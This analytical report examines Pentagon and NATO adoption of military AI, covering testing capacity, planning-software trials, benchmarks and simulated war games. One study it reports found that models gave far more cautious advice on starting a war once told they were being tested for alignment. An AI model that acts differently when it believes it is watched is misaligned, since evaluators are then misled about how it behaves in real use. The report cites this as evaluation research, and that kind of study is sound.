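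The board comes under Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved the Chief Digital and AI Office from the deputy secretary to Michael, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in that office, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets it move much more quickly. It also means that the official who has to deliver models quickly supervises the staff responsible for saying when a model isn't ready.

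The strategy highlights seven "pace-setting projects". GenAI.mil is the department's general AI platform, and Enterprise Agents covers office work. Swarm Forge tries out new tactics, Ender's Foundry builds simulations, Open Arsenal turns technical intelligence into weapons, and Project Grant deals with deterrence. Agent Network, the project closest to a commander's decisions, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

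Hegseth wanted initial demonstrations within six months, by 9 July. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. GenAI.mil already had well over a million users by then, so the missing demonstrations were presumably for some or all of the other six projects. The Pentagon may have held classified demonstrations, but it has given outsiders no evidence that Agent Network works, and this is the project where a mistake could do the most damage.

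### NSPM-11 and the duty to test

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 orders agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that target appears only in Hegseth's January strategy. NSPM-11 gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

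Assurance is one of its four pillars, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test and validate them. No company may have the power to disable a system, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule addresses the fear behind the Anthropic dispute. It also means the Pentagon can keep using the version it has tested, because a vendor cannot replace a model on its own.

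The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A model that accurately summarises a ten-year-old record meets that definition, so an agency could certify it as reliable and still give a commander an outdated description of a school as a naval base.

Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. They are partly right. The memorandum gave Hegseth and the directors of national intelligence and the National Security Agency until 3 October to write a joint strategy for AI risk and submit standard test methods. These officials decide how agencies should test, but no specific person or office has to test a given model before a command uses it, or has the power to stop the release if the model fails. A planned AI test range depends on money from Congress.

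The accountability pillar does not fill this gap. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but not on the accuracy of intelligence about a foreign building.

NSPM-11 also required the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to develop, by the same October date, a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. This training could help users directly. Maven's users had no such formal training during the Iran war.

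### What the Pentagon had cut

In the usual test cycle, the office that buys a system first checks that it meets its specification. A separate military test agency then has ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions and records what goes wrong. For major systems, the Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees these trials and reports to Congress each year.

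On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. The office had filled 106 of the 126 at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He also ended its contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reported that the plan also kept 15 military staff and one senior leader. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 civilian posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

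The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished their tests and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO they each had more programmes than before, sometimes in fields they didn't know. In February 2026 the office was watching only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway, which is faster because it skips traditional purchasing steps, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. One of the two directorates the office lost had handled emerging technologies.

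GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, though it had no confirmed case. In August the Office of Senator Warren (2026) called the cuts "costly and reckless" and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify them.

The testing office mainly deals with weapon programmes, so it probably would not have examined every new version of Claude or Gemini even at full strength. Its loss matters more for platforms such as Maven. Maven's performance depends on the data, the screen and the user together, so a trial with real operators is the best way to test it.

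The Pentagon also had rules specifically for AI. It adopted ethical principles in February 2020, and a 2022 Responsible AI plan turned them into 64 tasks. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that the department aimed to complete 76 per cent of these by the end of fiscal 2025. In April 2026, more than six months after that date, it had completed about 55 per cent, with 29 tasks unfinished.

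The division that supports this work had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the services did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

Much of this weakness predates Hegseth's strategy, and the gap in meetings began under the previous administration. In the summer of 2025, GAO asked 10 military organisations about one AI use each. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified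 systems, and the Air Force reported that vendors revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms. Ten cases can't represent the whole department, but they suggest that parts of it were already struggling to check AI systems before being asked to field new models within 30 days.

### What a buyer can test in 30 days

Suppose a command wants a new model to summarise target files, which describe a building and explain why it is a target. The officer who reads a summary needs to know that it preserves the dates, sources and doubts in the file. The table lists the steps a careful buyer would take, with rough estimates of whether each fits into 30 days.

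| Step | What the buyer learns | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Install the model and approve its security | Whether it runs safely on the network | Yes, if the network already hosts that vendor |
| Ask the old and new versions the same questions | Which answers have changed | Yes, within a day or two |
| Collect past files and have analysts write model answers | Nothing yet, but grading depends on it | Probably not, but the command can reuse the set |
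| Have analysts grade the new summaries | How often the model drops a date or hides a doubt | Yes, for a few thousand files |
| Plant errors and watch officers work against the clock | Whether users notice mistakes | Only if the trial is ready to start |
| Compare a sample of files with fresh evidence | How many records are stale | Probably not, but this need not wait for a new model |
| Keep checking samples after release | Which faults appear only in real use | No, because it continues as long as the model is in use |

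Analysts can rule out rarer errors only by grading more summaries. If they grade *n* summaries and find no serious error, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 summaries without a serious error. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for ten analysts. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take them about six months. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, so at one summary per target, even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have meant about 13 faulty summaries. Software can quickly check simple points, such as whether a summary preserves a date from the source, while analysts check the harder ones.

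A well-prepared buyer can therefore learn a lot in a month, while an unprepared one would probably spend it collecting files. The work also recurs with each release. If three vendors each release a new version every three months, the buyer receives one a month on average, and a team that needs 30 days for each will be working continuously.

General test scores are a poor substitute for tests of the specific task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Vendors have since replaced those models. The questions also tested what a model remembers, whereas a model writing a target summary starts from a file it can read. The figures are therefore a weak guide to today's target summaries, but their wide range supports Kane and Chaudhry's point that reliability varies enormously by task.

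Grading a model's summaries would not have revealed the error at Minab, because the error was in the file itself. Comparing files with new images tests the database rather than the model. A command can therefore do it in a quiet month, regardless of when vendors release models, and the 30-day target does not justify skipping it.

### GenAI.mil and half a million agents

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini model. It grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million in mid-June (Constantin, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). Constantin calls these daily users, though other outlets just say users. By early July, the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). A top official said in September that more than two million people had used it in one week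 (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). That is about two-thirds of the department's three million staff. Roughly half a million of them count as "power users" (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026).

New vendors have arrived more slowly. In June, the Pentagon was working towards an early July debut for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). Officials did not announce the arrival of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok until 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Adding a vendor takes more work than updating a model, but a delay of about seven weeks suggests that 30 days is ambitious even for the Pentagon's flagship platform.

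Users can also build *agents*, AI tools that follow standing instructions to carry out multi-step tasks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected a handful when Google's agent builder launched on the platform. Users made more than 40,000 in the first week and have since deployed over half a million, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page that does not give the number still in use.

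In February the Pentagon officially counted 378 AI uses across the department, though officials told GAO the true number was probably higher. This count is not directly comparable to the half a million agents, since one reported use may cover many agents. Three people in the Responsible AI division cannot review that many agents, so the person who builds an agent is probably often the only one who tests it.

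Most agents probably do dull but useful work. Michael said that AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Staff who know the subject can correct a bad draft before they send it.

The risk grows when an agent's output reaches people who don't know how the agent works. For example, a sergeant might build an agent to condense overnight intelligence reports and tell it to leave out uncertain items so that everything fits on a page. An operations officer copies the page into a briefing, and the commander sees a picture of the enemy that seems certain, with no sign that an agent wrote it or left anything out. A month later, the vendor's new model replaces the old one and the agent starts to omit different things, but the sergeant has moved to another post.

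### The argument over speed

Hegseth is right that rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and GAO agrees. His complaint about old rules also has outside support. GAO has urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and listen to users throughout, and Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. A single test before release works better for a radar than for a model that changes every few months. The Pentagon has also started to write new rules. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on such development took effect on 8 September.

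Delay also does harm, because staff who wait for a better model keep making the old one's mistakes. On the first day of the Iran war, a small team produced the tool that warned drone crews during the fighting, and a year of trials would have kept it out of the war. Stanley told an AFCEA audience that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go".

Whether it is better to wait depends largely on how soon staff would notice a fault in the new model. Suppose that a command processes 1,000 files a month, and that its old model misreports 2 per cent of them and the new one 1 per cent. Waiting five months for a full test would then result in 50 avoidable errors. But suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the new model has a hidden fault and misreports 10 per cent. Fielding it at once would prevent an average of 45 errors over the five months, but add an average of eight for every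 month that the fault goes unnoticed. Immediate fielding would therefore lead to fewer errors on average if staff would spot the fault within about five and a half months.

Somebody would probably spot an error in a report to Congress within days. Finding one in a target file could take years, since the Minab record stayed wrong for about a decade and vendors get little feedback from classified networks. So the case for speed is much stronger for office work than for targeting, but Hegseth set the same 30-day deadline for both.

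Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing a model into the field can backfire, because if nobody has worked out how it fails, its users learn to distrust it and stop using it. In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon likewise expected evidence of safety to reduce hesitation and so speed adoption. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that early results have not always lived up to the hype. GenAI.mil's growth suggests that distrust is not holding back adoption, although people who trust a model to write memos may not trust it to help with targeting.

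Kane and Chaudhry also warn that officers may defer too much to a model, because a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates is easy to accept. Both warnings can hold, because one officer may ignore a model after a single bad answer while another accepts everything it produces. Both officers could judge its answers better if they knew how often it omits a date or a sign of uncertainty, but the Pentagon must first measure how often this happens.

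## Machine-written plans under test

In an Air Force trial in Las Vegas in autumn 2025, the best planning software produced workable plans 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for trained people. The software took under a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes. These are the most favourable public figures for letting a machine draft a commander's options, and they come from the organisation developing the software. The Pentagon has also brought commercial planning tools into the headquarters that would run a war with China, but it has published far less about how well those tools work.

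### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a US programme to bring language models into *theatre-level* planning, which covers how a regional command would fight over weeks or months. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced in March 2025 that Scale AI would lead it. Scale AI builds the agents, Microsoft supplies the language model technology and Anduril contributes its Lattice platform, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Lattice combines data from drones and other sensors. Defense One (2025) reported that the work would include planning campaigns and allocating resources, and that DIU did not disclose the contract's value.

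According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), the system is meant to read large volumes of operational data, look for patterns, and draft plans and orders. It is also meant to wargame courses of action automatically against a simulated enemy to see where they fail.

Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to be the first to receive Thunderforge. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes Bob Stephenson, an official at Indo-Pacific Command, as saying in May 2025 that the command was already using a language model to assess courses of action. The command was about to use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, quoting an IEEE Spectrum article, mentions a test in a June tabletop exercise and describes the project as still in its early stages.

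The IEEE Spectrum article describes several agents that criticise a war plan from the viewpoints of different military domains and flag weaknesses the human planners missed. Like the tool that warned drone crews in the Iran war, these agents can make mistakes without doing much harm, unless planners treat a lack of objections as approval.

Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of public sector, said the company's agents would fuse their separate analyses into one view, and that a human would then judge the options they generated. If the agents all query the same databases, their agreement would be weak evidence that the view is correct. An officer who sees only finished options is also less likely to think of one the system never generated.

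Bryce Goodman, who led the programme for DIU, admitted that a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia, an error any planner would catch.

Neither DIU nor the two commands appear to have published a comparison of Thunderforge's plans with a human staff's. Scale AI, the lead contractor, complains in a policy paper that AI wargaming experiments are "fragmented, weakly instrumented" and produce too little comparative evidence to guide purchases. The company wants more such experiments and would profit from them, but its role also makes it well placed to judge the existing ones.

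### The Air Force's DASH trials

The Air Force has published more about its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials that usually last two weeks. Software developers work beside battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight, and write tools for one part of the battle managers' job. The battle managers then work through simulated combat with and without the tools. Most of the published numbers come from articles by Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the wing that hosts the trials.

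DASH 1, in spring 2025, covered working out which actions against a given object are possible, permissible and desirable. Battle managers first went through a scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the tools generated three times as many valid solutions. The machines made errors about as often as people did. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain part of the gain in speed, but it could hardly explain all of it.

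DASH 2, held that summer, focused on choosing the best weapon for an identified target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold.

In the Air Force's account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was as accurate as people. The Air Force's general, Claude, said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". They could both be right if the people's options were often not fully viable either.

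Henley also says that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70 per cent validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and a person spending one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check them all. In practice, a commander will look at the few options that the software ranks highest. The quality of the ranking therefore matters much more than the number of options, but the Air Force does not appear to have published any figures on ranking quality.

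DASH 3 began in September 2025 and required complete courses of action, including the refuelling, reconnaissance and other support that a strike needs. Six companies and one military team built the tools, and American, Canadian and British operators used them. The headline figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, published in January 2026.

The comparison favours the software in one respect, because it sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for people in general. Suppose that each of the seven teams' tools produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and that judges graded 30 plans from each. Luck alone would then raise the best tool's score to about 93 per cent on average. But even 85 per cent is far above 48 per cent, so the software probably did beat the people at this task.

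Henley's article does not name the judges, give their standard for "viable" or say whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team that oversees the tools' development. The people's 48 per cent may mean that trained officers get about half of such plans wrong in 19 minutes, or that the judges failed plans for leaving out a supporting aircraft that an officer would normally arrange later by phone.

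Even with these doubts, using a machine saves enough time to allow for checking its plan. If the machine wrote a plan in one minute and a planner spent ten minutes testing it against the weather forecast and the tanker schedule, the planner would still finish well before the unaided team.

In May 2026 the Air Force chained the three steps together in a trial called MASH, using a different team's tool for each. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that they could now finish five or six. The team had also had a week's practice by then. Chaining tools can also compound their errors. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only 73 per cent of the time.

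Operators in MASH served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is excellent for improving software quickly but poorly suited to impartial evaluation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further DASH that gave a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew more ambiguous problems, but does not report what share of the plans were viable.

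| Trial | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Find possible actions | No absolute figures | Seven times faster | Errors on a par with people |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapon to target | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in 8 seconds | "On par" with people; 70 per cent valid in one case |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Write a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | People 48 per cent viable; best tool 97 per cent |
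| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in about the same time | None |

The DASH tools were built for narrow jobs, and the Air Force's articles do not say how many of them rely on language models. The tools' results are therefore weak evidence of how a vendor's general-purpose model would perform when a headquarters asks it to write a plan.

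### Why a complete-looking plan can fail

US joint doctrine requires a course of action to be adequate for the mission, feasible with the forces available, acceptable in cost and risk, distinguishable from the other options, and complete. A reader can largely judge whether a plan is complete and distinguishable by reading it, but its feasibility depends on outside facts, such as tonight's cloud cover.

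The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an example Claude gave from DASH 2. The software paired a target with a weapon that uses an infrared sensor but did not account for cloudy weather. Infrared sensors detect heat, which thick cloud blocks. The aircraft, weapon and target were all real, and the plan might have worked on a clear day.

Range can cause the same kind of problem. In a hypothetical case, a plan assigns a jet that can strike 900 kilometres from its base to a target 800 kilometres away. But the route has to bend around an air defence site, which makes the trip 1,000 kilometres, so the jet needs a tanker. If the only tanker is free 20 minutes too late, the plan fails, even though every sentence in it is clear and most are correct.

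A plan of this sort succeeds only if all its essential details are right. If it has *n* such details and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance that the whole plan works = *p*ⁿ

A plan that depends on 30 details, each right 99 per cent of the time, works only 74 per cent of the time. For the plan to work 97 per cent of the time, each detail has to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. A planner who spot-checks five details of a bad plan will probably find no errors.

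Part of the remedy is to have ordinary software calculate the fuel, distances and timings, which it does much more reliably than people. The DASH 3 tools took account of fuel, time and routes. But such software accounts only for the constraints its builders included and the data it receives. Claude blamed the errors in DASH 2 on the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better.

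DASH 3 did not fully test whether they had. The simulation could not properly represent weather, so people introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund reported that his team had seen no hallucinations, which Breaking Defense (2026) called a stark contrast with the subtle errors of earlier tests. But a plan can leave out the weather, as the software did with the infrared weapon in DASH 2, without containing any false statement.

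Rating a plan's viability also assumes that the target was correctly identified. The teams in DASH 2 began with a target that somebody had already identified. A plan to strike the Minab compound could have had the right weapon, route and timing, and been rated fully viable, even though the building was a school.

### What language models leave out

Tests of general language models have produced less favorable results than DASH. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan, an earlier Scale AI system, lacked the computational and geospatial reasoning needed to work out whether a jet can reach its target. After experiments at the US Army War College, an article in *Military Strategy Magazine* questioned whether language models are yet suited to planning above the tactical level. Models have improved since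 these tests.

A much more detailed test, also from Scale AI, appeared in October 2026. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. The staff lists its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks, and what the commander still needs to find out.

Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports were unconfirmed and some figures conflicted, as they would in a real headquarters. Each model read the documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. A separate model then graded the brief against the experts' list of requirements, 1,257 in all.

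In one scenario, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while its staff also prepares unapproved plans for regime change. One requirement is that the brief recognise the tension between the two and keep them apart. No document states the tension as a finding, so the model has to infer it.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. In the pooled results of the main test, models met 58 per cent of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, 49 per cent of those that needed several documents, and 33 per cent of those that needed inference. They did worst at listing the information a commander needs before deciding, where they met 31 per cent of the requirements. This is a serious weakness for oracle use, because a commander whose brief omits the open questions has no reason to send someone to look.

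About 60 per cent of the models' failures on required items were omissions, while under 2 per cent were wrong or unsupported statements. The benchmark also lists mistakes that a brief should avoid, such as presenting a moderately confident judgement as confirmed fact. Every model averaged between three and five of these mistakes per brief, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, averaging 3.1, but ranked only fifth for coverage.

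The test also produced refusals of the kind that worried the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. The content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine briefs mid-sentence, including every brief the model attempted on one of the ten crises.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human planners write briefs for comparison. A tired staff with only an hour might also miss half the requirements, and the human results in DASH 3 give some reason to suspect this. The models also worked from a single prompt, at moderate effort. A system that reads the documents several times and checks its own draft might do much better. The benchmark can be used on such systems, so Scale AI could test Thunderforge on it, but the company does not appear to have published a score.

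To check the benchmark's grading model, four credentialed planners graded a sample of 190 items. Their average agreement was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model agreed with the planners' majority at 0.54, so it did at least as well as a typical planner. If experts disagree this much about whether a brief meets a single, narrowly worded requirement, the share of plans counted as "viable" in the DASH figures may depend a good deal on who is judging.

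Automated grading will probably be necessary anyway, since no staff can read 6,000 options an hour. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decisions under the laws of war, found that models' verdicts matched those of human experts 88.9 per cent of the time when they followed a checklist written by military lawyers. They did substantially worse using their own legal judgement. The comparison covered only 27 cases, but like *MA-Bench* it suggests that a model can quickly apply an expert's standard that someone still has to write.

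### Models in simulated crises

Other researchers put models in charge of simulated countries and observe their decisions. In 2025, Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, ran 90 simulated air conflicts set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one model played all six countries. Each country chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on military, dual-use and purely civilian targets.

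Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals, which the laws of war forbid, and on dual-use targets such as power plants, which may be lawful. Drinkall measured moral risk by the number of civilian deaths expected from each strike, estimated from a few real attacks of the same kind. For example, a strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and a strike on a hospital as 210.

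| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Region made little difference, but the choice of model mattered a lot, at least between Llama and Gemini. Drinkall concludes that when a military chooses a model, it also chooses a level of legal and moral risk.

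In simulations with any civilian strikes, the average works out to about five for each model. The models therefore differed in how often a conflict led to civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes followed the first. This is possibly because the six countries were reacting to one another, so a first strike on a city led to more.

The figures are less alarming when compared with random play. Six countries taking three actions per turn over 14 turns make 252 choices. Five of the 30 listed actions were strikes on civilian targets, so a player choosing at random would have made about 42 such strikes per simulation. Even Llama made fewer than four. Half the listed actions were strikes of some kind, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Vendors have also replaced all three models, so the rates describe superseded versions. The method is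 still useful to a buyer, who could run the same crises on each new version and compare the rates.

In a larger experiment from September 2026, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and the models gave 12,800 answers. The average rating was about 21, so the models were generally reluctant.

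Chupilkin then added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. Willingness fell in every model, to an average of about 7. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 afterward.

An office that tests a vendor's model with questions that look like an examination may see cautious advice and approve the model, but officers may then get bolder advice when they ask about a real operation. The remedy is to write test questions that look like ordinary work. Chupilkin's scenarios describe each factor only as "low" or "high", so they can't show how large the effect would be in a real headquarters.

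People also behave differently when they know they are being watched, which is one reason a simulation is a limited guide to how a real staff would behave. The battle managers in Las Vegas had developers beside them and a reason to look hard for faults. A two-week trial cannot show whether the same officers would still check the weather forecast in the fifth month of a war, after hundreds of good plans in a row.

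A simulated enemy does only what the designers thought of. The designers also know what is at each location because they put it there, so a record is out of date only if they make it so. A real staff can check information in ways that a simulation usually doesn't allow, such as calling the tanker squadron or asking a pilot who flew the route last week. Replacing the staff with software might not lower scores in a simulation, because human planners couldn't make those checks there either.

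### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasting provides some of the best evidence in the models' favour, because anyone can check the answers. The forecasting website Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that on questions from May to August a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

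Scoring rules reward forecasters for giving honest probabilities. The Brier score, a simple one, squares the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Metaculus uses a different formula for the same purpose. A lucky guess can earn a good score on one question, but a good score over hundreds of questions requires good judgement.

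An intelligence staff spends much of its time on similar questions, such as whether a government will close its airspace or whether a ceasefire will hold. On such questions, a good bot's forecasts would now be about as useful to a commander as a good professional's. This is a major change from 2025, and a small force without experienced analysts has the most to gain from it.

The question of whether a particular compound is a depot differs from these partly because it is a single question. If an adviser says "80 per cent", a commander would need about 30 resolved questions to tell with reasonable confidence whether such claims come true 80 per cent of the time or only 60. A strike resolves one question at most.

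The military's question is also secret, so few people can see the records that the force gives a model on a classified network and notice a mistake. Bots on Metaculus can use news reports that thousands of readers have already compared and corrected. Public questions also have a fixed date and a clear rule for settling them, whereas the military may take months to find out what it hit, or may never publish the answer. If the commander decides not to strike, nobody learns what the strike would have done.

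The enemy also tries to make the model's answer wrong by hiding launchers and building decoys. If it can buy or download a similar model, it can give that model the same problem, see which course of action ranks first and prepare for it. A model that is well calibrated on questions nobody has tampered with, such as inflation forecasts on Metaculus, may be badly overconfident when an enemy is working against it.

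A command could close part of this gap by keeping its own scores. Every evening it could ask the model which of ten known launchers will move before morning, then check the results the next day. After a month it would have 300 answers about a real opponent, based on its own secret records. That would be enough to show whether it could trust the model's "80 per cent" for launchers, but it would learn nothing about the model's reliability on schools.

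## Buyers outside the United States: NATO, Switzerland and China

NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025, less than four months after the Swiss army's staff had advised its chief not to use the company's software. China's armed forces, which Palantir will not supply, adapt models that companies publish for anyone to download. All three have had to consider carefully who controls the software, but none appears to have published figures on how often the software's answers are right.

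### NATO's six-month purchase

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys technology for the alliance, finalised the deal on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. The alliance did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). It bought the system while its members were arguing over President Trump's tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance.

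The user is Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. NCIA lists the intended uses as intelligence fusion and targeting, battlespace awareness and planning, and faster decisions. These uses cover most of what a headquarters does. Fusion, which means combining reports from different sources, is the core of all-source analysis. The announcement mentions large language models without naming any, and gives no accuracy standard the system had to meet.

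NATO could buy Maven quickly because Palantir had a finished product that US commands already used, and NATO could reasonably treat their experience as a kind of test. But Maven's output depends heavily on its data, and NATO's data come from 32 members with their own formats, languages and secrecy rules. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* quotes Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the task force, as telling a Brussels conference, "We're drowning with data, but we're starving for wisdom". A platform that works well with Central Command's databases could still mislabel a Polish report or miss a Turkish one.

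NCIA expected Allied Command Operations to start using the Maven Smart System by mid-May 2025. That August, the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which directs NATO's largest exercises, was training selected staff to use it. The centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) describes using the system in that year's Steadfast Duel exercise as a crucial step towards full capability. In March 2026 Janes, a defence publisher, reported that the system was running at SHAPE and at the joint force headquarters in Brunssum, in the Netherlands. Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO deputy commander, said NATO was only beginning to understand what the system could do for it.

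Three months later, on 22 June, the system reached full operational capability. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that it had met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements and received full security accreditation for classified networks. David said that NATO could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities".

NATO's own wording is narrower. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes the capability as "technical", which seems right for what NATO has made public. Accreditation means that security officials trust the system to protect secrets. It does not measure how often a summary leaves out a date, or whether an officer in Brunssum would notice. NATO may have measured this in private. The Steadfast Duel exercise would have been a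 good opportunity, because the organisers of an exercise invent the enemy and know the right answers. They could plant ten outdated reports and count how many reach the commander. But exercises exist mainly to train people, so organisers do not necessarily record such errors.

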